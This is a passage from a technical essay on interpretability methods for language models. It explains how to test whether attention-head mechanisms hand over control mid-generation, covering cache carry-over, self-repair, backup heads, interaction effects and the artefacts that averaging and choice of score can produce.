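This prompt was unusual because 17 and 15 were nearly tied. Before the edit, the log probability of "7" as the second digit was 0.39 higher than that of "5", and the edit lowered this difference to −0.03. On another prompt, a slightly stronger edit lowered the difference from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. Scoring only the final answers would have missed the carry-over on that prompt.

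An edit in an earlier layer can change more of the cache. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) uses a similar design, with an edit in layer 43 and the same next token in both conditions, and notes that the cache entries computed up to that layer can't contain any trace of the edit. By the same reasoning, if all of A's heads were in a model's last layer, ablating them could affect later steps only through the text. Ablating heads in early layers can change the cache in almost every layer above them.

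### Six cells instead of four

Three ablation windows and two measurement windows give six cells. The following invented ablation effects come from a model that hands over from A to B at the candidate step, with the text held fixed:

| A ablated | Effect before the step | Effect after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step only | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| After the step only | 0 | 0.05 |
| Throughout | 3.0 | 1.2 |

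The 1.2 in the top row is carry-over through the cache. The model doesn't use A after the step, as the 0.05 shows, but it still uses something A stored earlier. An experimenter who ablated A throughout would see effects of 3.0 and 1.2 and might conclude that A was still contributing after the step.

Published ablations often cover the whole run. For example, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suppressed 25 features related to reasoning in Qwen3-4B, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. This is good evidence that the features matter, but it can't show when they matter.

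The zero in the table is not evidence, because this cell would be zero for any head in any model. This matters most for B. If an experimenter ablates B only after the step, output before the step will be unharmed even in a model that needed B from its first word. A double dissociation requires four results, and one is that B has no effect before the step. The experimenter can show this only by ablating B before the step.

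Carry-over can also build up within a window. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) points out that an edit to a model's activations spreads upwards through the layers and forwards into later tokens, so repeating it at every step can amplify its effect. If the experimenter ablates A for twenty steps, the effect at the twentieth includes any damage the first nineteen left in the cache. To test whether the model needs A at the twentieth step, the experimenter has to ablate A at that step alone.

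### Why a real handover usually fails in free generation

In free generation, the ablated model continues from its own output. In the motto example, where the model quotes with A and comments with B, ablating A might make it write "brass hinges" instead of "brass herons" and go on to discuss hinges. The comment would then be wrong even though B works normally.

The handover then fails the test because ablating A appears to do harm after the step. The other three results can still match the predictions: ablating A spoils the quotation, ablating B leaves the quotation intact, and ablating B spoils the comment. An experimenter would probably read this as a mixture in which the model needs A throughout and B only later. If the ablated model never closes the quotation, there may be no comment to score.

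Carry-over can last a long time even when A gets only one token wrong. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that DeepSeek trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be much longer than reasoning that starts with "To" or "First". The researchers took the first 50 to 200 tokens of existing reasoning, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue.

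On school maths problems with 200-token openings, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. In the other two models, changing to "To" or "First" cut it by 49–66%. The smallest model still answered 86.3% of the problems correctly, compared with 88.6% before the replacement, which suggests that the inconsistent opening had not simply confused it. On programming problems, the same kind of change shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5–13%.

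The first token's influence also varied across positions. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities after the two versions of the opening, and 10% of positions accounted for about 69–82% of the total difference. They then prevented the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, which reduced the gap in reasoning length between "First" and "Okay" by 51–96%. Blocking attention to the first token at every third position reduced the gap less, even though it affected more positions.

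An average over a long measurement window could therefore hide carry-over. If ablating A lowers the correct token's log probability by 1.0 at 10 of 100 steps and has no effect at the rest, the average drop is 0.10. This is within the negligible range of −0.2 to 0.2 in the earlier example, even though the ablation cuts the token's probability by 63% at each affected step. Checking the largest effects in the window as well as the average could reveal such carry-over.

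### Keeping the text fixed and the cache clean

Fixing the prefix removes the text route, because the comment then always follows the quotation produced by the intact model. Every token in the prefix has to match, because Liu and colleagues found that a single early difference had large effects.

The fixed prefix doesn't close the cache route. To close it as well, the experimenter lets the intact model process everything up to the candidate step, saves its cache, and disables A only from there on. This is the "after the step only" row of the table.

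Berg and Kaiser (2026) measured the two routes separately in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, using steering (adding a vector to the model's activations) instead of ablation. Their models wrote passages about two made-up places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While a model wrote about one of them, Berg and Kaiser added a vector associated with good or bad feelings. They then switched off the steering and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

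The steered passages were more positive or negative, and they still influenced the choice through the text route, when the unsteered model reprocessed the conversation from the beginning. With the same text, keeping the original cache, which contained traces of the steering, shifted the choice further. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects.

This method carries over to ablation. Let the model write with A disabled before the step, then restore A and score the later output with either the original cache or one that the intact model has rebuilt from the same text:

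text route = harm with the ablated model's text and a rebuilt cache

cache route = harm with that text and the original cache − harm with that text and a rebuilt cache

Harm here means that the ablated model scores lower than the intact model ordinarily does. The ablated model may have written a different quotation, so the score has to be one that applies to different texts, such as whether the comment correctly describes the motto in the prompt.

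The cache effect could have depended on the unusual text that the intervention produced, so Berg and Kaiser ran a second experiment in which the model wrote every passage without steering. They applied steering only while the model processed the finished text to build its cache, and the cache effect was similar. It was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

### Relay or independent successor?

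B can take over from A in two ways. In a relay, A stores a result in the cache and B reads it after the step. If B is an independent successor, it uses the prompt and the written text and does not depend on anything A stored. Both count as handovers because A's heads do no work after the step.

An independent successor and a relay have different consequences for anyone who modifies the model. Altering A leaves the later text unchanged only if B is an independent successor and the text before the step stays the same. In a relay, altering A can change the later text even if every word before the step is the same.

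Two ablations of A distinguish the effect of a damaged cache from the effect of losing A after the step. Both use the intact model's text and score the output after the step. The first disables A before the step, then restores it but keeps the damaged cache. The second starts with an undamaged cache and disables A only after the step.

| | A ablated before the step | A ablated after the step |
|---|---|---|
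| Independent successor | no effect | no effect |
| Relay | harm | no effect |
| A still in use | harm or no effect | harm |

The usual ablation of B is still necessary to show that B has taken over.

Damaging the cache could harm later output even if B doesn't need A's result, because ablating A might have left unusual vectors in the cache that disrupt whatever reads them. Ablating random heads before the step helps to check for this. A stronger test would be to insert cache entries from a run in which A stored a different result and see whether the later output changes to match. Huang and Liu did this with their swap, and the model wrote "5" with the edited entries and "7" with the original ones.

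The experimenter also has to show that B is what reads the stored result. One way is to leave the cache damaged but set the outputs of B's heads to what they would have been with a clean cache. If B is the reader, this should remove most of the harm.

Huang and Liu ran a similar test on the run that answered 15. They computed what each head in layer 33 would have output if the stored values in layers 32 and 33 had come from the unedited run. Substituting this output for one head reversed 36% of the edit's effect and restored the answer to 17. Doing the same for the layer's other 31 heads together reversed only 8%, but it also restored 17 because the two answers were so close. The single head therefore seems important for reading the stored information, but most of the effect reached the output in other ways.

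Preventing B from attending to earlier positions is a simpler check, but it can miss a relay. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes a method that hides chosen positions from later steps without changing the cache, and notes that this leaves intact whatever the model computed before the block began. In the motto example, the closing quotation mark may already carry a summary of the quotation. If B uses that summary, hiding the quoted words won't stop B, even though the summary depends on A's work.

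### Early effects with both routes open

An intervention can work best at the first step even if the mechanism it acts on also matters later. He et al. told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer maths problems directly, then steered one reasoning-related feature at the first generation step. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and the average output grew from 17 tokens to 83. When they steered at a single later step instead, the benefit dropped sharply, and it soon almost disappeared as they moved that step later. The benefit of steering ten features faded more gradually with delay.

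This looks like a mechanism that the model needs only at the start, but the text already written could have the same effect. In one example from He and colleagues, the unsteered model's most likely first tokens were figures and a dollar sign, while the steered model's was "Let", a common start to an explanation. Some direct answers ended after about three tokens, so a later intervention might have come after the answer was complete. Giving the unsteered model "Let" as its first token would show how much of the improvement comes from that word alone.

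Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, moved activations between runs that gave correct and false answers to the same prompt. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon". He replaced one layer's activations at one step with those from a run that had given the opposite kind of answer, then let the model continue. At the best layer for each direction, this turned a false answer into a correct one in 33.3% of trials and a correct answer into a false one in 87.5%. He concludes that a model is easily led into a false answer and is hard to bring back to a correct one.

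That gap is less secure than it looks, because each figure comes from 24 trials and is the best of 28 layers. He also tested the same intervention, in layer 20 at step 1, in three separate comparisons:

| Comparison | False to correct | Correct to false |
|---|---|---|
| Between layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Between steps | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Between numbers of steps | 12.5% | 58.3% |

The range in the middle row covers all the steps he tested. The 87.5% result did not replicate when he repeated the intervention. Sampling the prompts again without intervention gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, so many of the changes from correct to false might have happened anyway. A better baseline would restart correct runs from the same step without replacing anything.

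The written text may also explain why false answers were hard to correct. By step 1, the model has already written its first token. If it has begun to write "Yangon", inserting activations from a correct run doesn't remove that token, which stays in the model's input at every later step. Replacing the activations at four steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar attributes this to a stable internal state that takes repeated intervention to escape, but the model might instead have needed repeated intervention to counteract the written token. Replacing that token along with the activations would help separate these explanations.

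## What can fake the pattern or hide a real handover?

Carry-over and other problems can make a real handover look like a mixture. An experiment can also produce all four results of a temporal double dissociation in a model with no handover.

### Choosing heads by their timing

An experimenter can create the pattern by selecting heads that show it. Suppose they ablate each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B in turn, label the ten whose effects fall most at the candidate step "A" and the ten whose effects rise most "B", and then run the test on the same prompts. Even if no head's importance changes, noise that gives the before-minus-after difference a standard deviation of 0.10 will produce an average fall of about 0.27 in A and an average rise of about the same size in B. On new prompts, both averages should be close to zero.

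Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience. Researchers record a group of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their activity in the first recording, and the two subgroups seem to respond in opposite directions. Some of the quiet neurons were probably quiet only by chance, so their activity would have risen even without the manipulation.

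The same thing can happen when choosing the time. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites a study that openly reported choosing its time windows after looking at where the recordings differed. Choosing the candidate step from the ablation curves would be the same mistake.

The usual remedy is to choose the heads and the step using one set of prompts, then run the test on another. The new prompts should also differ in topic and wording. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a component that seems responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on others.

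Held-out prompts remove the noise, but the choice of heads can still mislead. A large model probably has a few heads that matter only early in a text and a few that matter only late, even if the model relies mostly on heads that matter throughout. If an experimenter picks out those few, the pattern will hold up on new prompts but reveal little about the model as a whole. It is safer to choose heads by what they do, as Feucht and colleagues did with their copying scores, and to check how much of the behaviour is lost without them.

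### When one side is easier

A large effect from ablating B doesn't fully rule out an insensitive score, because a score can respond to severe damage but not to moderate damage.

To see how, suppose that a model is choosing between only two tokens. It gives each a raw score, called a logit, and the probability of the correct token depends on the margin m between the two logits:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

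Suppose ablating A in a model lowers the margin by 3 at every step. Ablating B doesn't change the margin before the candidate step but lowers it by 8 afterward. The later tokens are also much easier to predict.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | margin 1, probability 0.731 | margin 6, probability 0.998 |
| A ablated | margin −2, effect 1.81 | margin 3, effect 0.05 |
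| B ablated | margin 1, effect 0 | margin −2, effect 2.12 |

A contributes exactly as much after the step as before it, even though the four ablation effects look like a handover. Its later contribution is hidden because the model can lose 3 points of margin after the step and still give the right token a probability close to 1.

The experimenter can control for this by comparing tokens to which the intact model gives similar probabilities. At a later token with a margin of 1, ablating A would again have an effect of 1.81. The experimenter can also use the margin itself as the score, because it doesn't level off as the model becomes more certain.

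Matching has a drawback, though, because when nearly every token in a quotation is easy, the few uncertain ones may be unusual. Matching also doesn't replace the random-head controls.

### When the text demands something different

The prompt in the six-step example moves from copying random tokens to translating French words. The task therefore changes at the candidate step, which could produce the pattern even if nothing inside the model switches.

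The token heads and the concept heads might both run at every step. The next random token would depend on the token heads and the next translated word on the concept heads, because only those heads carry the information needed. Ablating each set would then give a perfect temporal double dissociation without showing that control had passed from one set to the other. It would show only that different outputs depend on different parts of the model, which the ordinary double dissociation between copying and translation had already shown.

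To rule this out, the experimenter has to hold the demand constant across the step. One way is to put some of the earlier material into the later text. With a fixed prefix, the experimenter decides what the text says, so the comment on the club's motto could include "nobody knows why brass herons would want a vote". Predicting "herons" after "brass" requires word-for-word copying here just as it does in the quotation. There are two main outcomes:

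- If ablating A harms "herons" in both places, the model still uses A whenever the text calls for exact copying.
- If ablating A harms "herons" only in the quotation, and ablating B harms it only in the comment, the model has changed how it copies.

Only the second outcome is good evidence that control passed from A to B. The intact model should also assign about the same probability to "herons" in both places.

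Another way is to use a single task throughout, such as copying a list of forty random words, with the candidate step after the twentieth word. If the model switches mechanisms there, a change in the kind of material can't explain it. But the experimenter needs an independent reason to expect a switch at that point.

The first outcome is still a handover in a loose sense, since the model relies on A for the quotation and mostly on B for the comment. But someone who disabled A after the quotation, expecting no effect on the comment, would damage the comment as soon as the model quoted the motto again.

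### One mechanism with uneven parts

A and B may also be unevenly specialised parts of one mechanism, much like the parts of Plaut's word-reading network. Suppose a model has twenty copying heads that all work the same way, but ten are better at finding text nearby and ten at finding text far back. The model quotes the end of a long letter and then its beginning. Ablating the first ten mainly harms the first quotation, and ablating the other ten mainly harms the second. The crossed results rule out a resource artefact, but it would be misleading to say that one mechanism took over from another, because all twenty heads do the same job.

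Plotting every copying head's effect before the step against its effect after it can help distinguish two mechanisms from one uneven mechanism. With two mechanisms, most heads should matter on only one side of the step, whereas I expect one uneven mechanism to give a continuous spread, with many heads that matter on both sides and A and B at the extremes. However, this check measures heads one at a time, and a head's effect measured this way can be much smaller than its contribution.

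### How a model repairs itself

Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found "name-mover" heads that help write "Mary", and backup heads that took over when the researchers removed the name movers. They suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

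In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

The repair happens within a single pass. Suppose that an attention layer normally adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token:

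1. The experimenter removes the layer's output, so the vector that the later layers read lacks this contribution.
2. A later attention layer responds to the changed vector by adding more to the correct token's logit than usual. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, this was layer 20.
3. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lower it less.
4. The final logit therefore falls by less than 2.0.

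In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, the measured effect in this example would be about 0.6. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward blocks lowering the logit less than usual. So compensation doesn't always mean that a second mechanism has taken over.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary training text. Repair varied a lot between prompts. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss. They traced part of the repair to normalisation, which rescales the vector according to its size. If removing a head makes the vector smaller, normalisation enlarges what remains.

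Self-repair can hide the harm that ablating A should do before the step. It can also fake part of the pattern if a backup is available only after the step. In that case, ablating A after the step will do little harm, even if the intact model still uses A as much as it did before. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect does not mean a component is unimportant.

### Finding the backups

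Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the repair in GPT-2 small in more detail. They scored the margin between the logit of the correct name and that of the other name. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to this margin, before and after they removed the three main name movers:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
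| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Final margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows don't add up to the final margin because other components also contribute. The name movers supplied 2.52, yet removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28. The eight known backups contributed 1.11 more after the removal, but the other heads changed by 1.16, so the backups are only part of the explanation for the small drop.

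To check that the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their usual values. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

Conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backups, measures the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again with the name movers already removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It needs both measurements because, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head. Given one known backup and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

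Any damage might make these same heads matter more, so Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal changed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. On new prompts, starting from these matched sets ranked the known backups higher only about 40% of the time, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

A third measure found the known backups even more reliably, scoring 97%. But it closely resembles the measure researchers originally used to identify them, so this success is partly circular. When the name movers were also removed, removing the third measure's top eight heads matched the effect of removing the real backups less closely than removing the top eight from conditional co-ablation did.

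The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The method's ranking correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four groups of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a known set of primary heads as its starting point. For a handover test, an experimenter could start from A's heads and see whether B's heads, or some third set, become more important when A is gone.

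### Holding the backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But it does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit.

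In a model, this means holding later components at their normal values while removing the one under study. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each group in GPT-2 small without holding anything else fixed, the backups seemed more important than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). When they averaged over cases with various later components held fixed, the name movers seemed more important (1.16 against 0.60).

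They also built JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of heads that do the most damage when removed together. They tested it on fifteen combinations of model and task, using a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the target behaviour is lost when a small set of heads is removed. With one setting per model, it averaged 0.65, barely above the 0.64 for ranking heads by their separate effects. Holding later components fixed during the search lowered the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Single ablations often work well enough, but they can fail badly when a strong backup exists.

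The same study shows that including heads that many tasks need can also hide a handover. On four of the five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by a faster approximate method disrupted the target task about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods. On three tasks, however, removing the faster method's heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target. If A contained heads like these, ablating it would harm performance on both sides of the candidate step even if the model had stopped using A's specialised heads. Measuring the damage to unrelated tasks would reveal the problem.

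### Ablating both at once

If A and B can cover for each other, ablating either one may do almost no harm. The experimenter then has to ablate both in the same run and calculate their interaction:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the separate effects, so more than half of the joint damage did not appear in the separate ablations. With both groups removed, the model still preferred the correct name about 71% of the time.

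An invented example shows how redundancy could hide a real handover completely. The intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.90 on both sides of the step. It normally uses A before the step and B after it, but each can take over if the other fails:

| | Effect before the step | Effect after the step |
|---|---|---|
| A ablated | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B ablated | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both ablated | 4.50 | 4.50 |
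| A ablated, B held at its normal output | 3.81 | 0.03 |
| B ablated, A held at its normal output | 0.03 | 3.81 |

The model needs at least one of the two mechanisms, because ablating both cuts the probability to 0.01, an interaction of 4.47 on each side. The first two rows alone suggest that it needs neither. The first three rows don't show which mechanism the model normally uses, since a model that used A throughout and kept B as a backup could give the same results. The handover is visible only in the last two rows, where the other mechanism can't respond to the damage.

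If both ablations together still do no harm, the model may have a third mechanism that can perform the task. An experimenter could add the third mechanism's heads to A or B, but the test would then cover mechanisms the model can use as well as those it normally uses.

A positive interaction can appear without a backup. If an easy token has a margin of 6, and ablating A and ablating B each lower the margin by 3, then each ablation alone lowers the log probability by 0.05, but both together lower it by 0.69. The interaction is 0.60, even though neither mechanism compensates for the other and their effects on the margin are additive. The experimenter should therefore calculate the interaction for the margin as well. Ablating random sets of the same size also helps. Gong and colleagues found that the effects of such sets were roughly additive in GPT-2 small.

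The interaction can also be negative. If B can't work without A's output, ablating either one might have an effect of 3.0, and ablating both would have the same effect, so the interaction would be −3.0. This would suggest that A and B are two stages of one process, and so be a reason to doubt that they take turns.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the joint effect of any set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus a separate interaction for every combination of two or more. The eleven heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment have 2,036 such combinations. Treating A and B as two units leaves only one combination, which is another reason to choose them before the test. The study also shows that adding up separate effects can be misleading. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the margin by 3.68, less than ablating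 only the 26 heads known to be involved in the task.

The experimenter can also quickly check whether interactions are likely to matter by measuring a head's importance in two ways. One is to put the head's output from a different prompt into a normal run, and the other is to put its normal output into a run on the different prompt. Without interactions, the two measurements agree. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads from the two methods had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word. The correlation was 0.509 on a version of the name task with less similar prompts.

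Strong interactions aren't universal. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) looked for them between components in different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found a measurable interaction in three of five versions of the name task.

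## Do partial or overlapping effects mean a handover or a mixture?

Suppose an experimenter has dealt with carry-over, self-repair and the other problems above, and ablating A still does some harm after the candidate step. On average, A's effect on the margin falls from 3.0 before the step to 0.8 after it, while B's rises from 0.5 to 2.4. Both mechanisms may contribute on both sides of the step, which would be a mixture, or each prompt may switch cleanly from A to B at a slightly different step. To tell these cases apart, we have to work out what each would look like step by step.

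### The margin as a weighted sum

Suppose again that the model is choosing between the right token and one rival, and let m(t) be the margin between their logits at step t. We can write it as

m(t) = a(t) · A + b(t) · B + r(t)

A and B stand here for what each mechanism adds to the margin at full strength. The weights a(t) and b(t) vary with the step between 0 and 1, and r(t) is the contribution of everything else in the model. Ablating mechanism A lowers the margin by a(t) · A, and ablating mechanism B lowers it by b(t) · B. If we plot these drops against the step, the two curves have the same shapes as the weights.

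The equation assumes that ablating A leaves b(t) and r(t) unchanged. Self-repair breaks this assumption, so the weighted sum works only for models or prompts where repair is weak, or when the experimenter keeps the backup components fixed.

The term r(t) can be large because mechanisms other than the two named ones may also contribute. Suppose a prompt lists several people and their drinks, then asks what Bob drinks. The prevailing explanation is a positional mechanism, which finds where Bob's group is in the list and retrieves the drink from there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two alternatives. A lexical mechanism retrieves the drink from the group that contains the name "Bob", and a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads from the drink back to itself. All three could raise the margin of the same token. An experimenter who knew of only two would find that their effects add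 up to less than the intact margin.

### Five arrangements and their curves

We set A and B to 4 and r(t) to 0 to keep the numbers simple, and follow the model from step 7 to step 12.

- **Sharp handover at step 10.** The weight a is 1 up to step 9 and 0 from step 10 on, and b = 1 − a.
- **Cross-fade.** The weight a(t) = (12 − t) ÷ 5 falls from 1 at step 7 to 0 at step 12, and b = 1 − a. At step 10, a is 0.4, so the two effects are 1.6 and 2.4.
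- **Constant mixture.** Both weights are 0.5 at every step.
- **B joins while A stays.** The weight a is 1 throughout, and b jumps from 0 to 1 at step 10. The intact margin grows from 4 to 8.
- **Redundancy.** The margin is 4 if either mechanism works and 0 if neither does. No fixed weights can describe this, because B makes up the whole loss when A is missing.

The table gives the fall in the margin at steps 7, 10 and 12:

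| | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp handover | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Cross-fade | 4, 1.6, 0 | 0, 2.4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Constant mixture | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| B joins while A stays | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4 | 4, 8, 8 |
| Redundancy | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4 |

A handover and a cross-fade have the same values at steps 7 and 12, so an experimenter who scores only the far ends of the text can't tell them apart. B's curve is the same whether B takes over from A or merely joins it, so the experimenter needs A's curve to tell those two cases apart.

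Redundancy and a constant mixture are easy to confuse because "both mechanisms are involved" describes either. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) separates them with terms from electronics. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, and an AND gate needs them all. The paper proves that damaging a working model fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while restoring parts of a damaged model fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates.

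With a total margin of 4, the two kinds of intervention would give these changes:

| | Ablate A in the intact model | Restore A after ablating both |
|---|---|---|
| ADDER (mixture) | −2 | +2 |
| OR (redundancy) | 0 | +4 |
| AND (each needs the other) | −4 | 0 |

Restoring A doesn't need a separate experiment, because the gain equals the effect of the joint ablation from the previous section minus the effect of ablating B alone.

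### How averaging fakes a cross-fade

Imagine that every prompt switches sharply from A to B, but at a step that varies evenly between 8 and 12. A fifth of the prompts switch at step 8, another fifth at step 9, and so on. The average over prompts then looks like this:

| Step | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts still using A | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Average effect of ablating A | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
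| Average effect of ablating B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

These averages are identical to the cross-fade curves above, although no prompt ever mixes the two mechanisms. At step 10, 40% of prompts have an effect of 4 and 60% have an effect of 0. In a real cross-fade, every prompt would have an effect of about 1.6.

The obvious remedy is to align the data from each prompt to the time of its own switch. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent with rats in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*. Each rat heard clicks from its left and right, and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The researchers used recordings of hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum to estimate when the rat made up its mind on each trial. These times varied widely. When the researchers aligned the trials to these decision times, the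 influence of the clicks on the rat's choice dropped abruptly to zero. When they aligned the same kind of data to the start of the sound, the influence changed smoothly, as in earlier studies.

Luo and colleagues could detect a time of commitment in only 34.7% of trials, and were more likely to detect one when the evidence was strong. They tested the clicks' influence on only 9,397 of 55,057 trials, because the test needed at least 0.2 seconds of sound before and after the estimated time. The abrupt drop in the clicks' influence is therefore good evidence about trials with a detected commitment time, but the change might have been more gradual in the others. A study of a language model would face the same problem if it could find when the switch happened for only some prompts.

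Dating the switches from the ablation effects would again be circular. Suppose that in a true cross-fade A's effect falls by 0.8 at each of five steps, and an experimenter dates each prompt's switch to the step with the largest measured fall. If differences between tokens add independent scatter with a standard deviation of 1 to each fall, the largest of the five will average about 2.0. Aligning the prompts on that step would then make a gradual decline look abrupt.

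Luo and colleagues avoided this by using neural activity to find when the change happened and testing it on behaviour. An experimenter could similarly use the activity of A's and B's heads to find when a model switches, then measure the ablation effects at the steps around the switch.

### Two clusters or one

Researchers can also look for a mixture of prompts without working out when any prompt switches. If prompts switch sharply, the effects at step 10 should form two clusters, one near 4 and one near 0. In a cross-fade, the effects should form a single cluster that moves from 4 to 0 over the steps.

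Clusters can be hard to see. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single hump if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks* (van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn, 2014) describes a test that doesn't require visible clusters. In their example, people solve a task using one of two strategies, each with its own distribution of response times. Changing how often people use each strategy changes the overall distribution, but the likelihood of one particular response time stays the same.

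This is simple to prove. Let f and g be the two distributions and p the share of trials with the first strategy. The overall distribution at a value x is

p · f(x) + (1 − p) · g(x)

Where the curves f(x) and g(x) cross, both have height h, so their weighted sum is h for any value of p. *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* notes that any behavioural or neurophysiological measure can be used, so there is no obvious reason not to use ablation effects.

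Suppose the effects of ablating A form a bell curve centred on 4 before a prompt's switch and on 0 after it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves cross at an effect of 2, where each has a height of 0.054. If the prompts switch sharply, the height at 2 should stay at 0.054 at every step from 7 to 12. In a cross-fade, the height at 2 rises to 0.399, more than seven times as large, when the centre of the single cluster reaches that value.

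The test assumes that only the proportions change between steps. If the tokens at step 11 are easier than those at step 8, the clusters themselves may shift, and there may be no fixed point even if each prompt switches sharply. A model that switches back and forth between A and B, using B more often as the text goes on, would also produce two clusters at every step, so the experimenter should follow individual prompts to check whether each switches only once.

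Even data from single trials can be ambiguous. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* tried to classify the dopamine signal on each trial as a gradual ramp or a sudden step. About half the trials fitted a ramp better and half a step. The paper still favoured ramps, based on three other lines of evidence. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, an article on how people learn, warns that smooth curves often fit apparent steps just as well or better, and that identifying real steps requires a very large number of observations.

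With a fixed prefix and mean ablation, a language model, unlike a rat or a person, shows essentially the same effect every time it is given the same prompt. The scatter comes mostly from differences between tokens. An experimenter can reduce it by writing many versions of each prompt with the same structure but different words, provided the switch comes at the same place in all of them.

### When the choice of score changes the answer

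All the curves so far use the margin. The probability of the right token is a logistic function of the margin, so it levels off near 1, as in the earlier example with easier tokens after the step. Margins of 2, 4 and 8 give probabilities of 0.881, 0.982 and 0.9997.

Take a constant mixture in which A always supplies half of the margin. The text becomes more predictable at the candidate step, so the intact margin doubles:

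| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | margin 4, probability 0.982 | margin 8, probability 0.9997 |
| A ablated | margin 2, probability 0.881 | margin 4, probability 0.982 |
| Fall in the margin | 2 | 4 |
| Fall in the probability | 0.101 | 0.018 |
| Fall in the log probability | 0.109 | 0.018 |

A matters about one-sixth as much after the step when measured by log probability, but twice as much when measured by the margin, even though its share hasn't changed.

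*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical memory experiment in which recall falls more steeply over time in one condition than in another. People don't necessarily forget faster in that condition, because recall only reflects the quality of the stored information, and the relation between the two may not be a straight line. Loftus drew four plausible relations. When he converted recall into quality, the difference in forgetting remained with two of them, disappeared with the third and reversed with the fourth.

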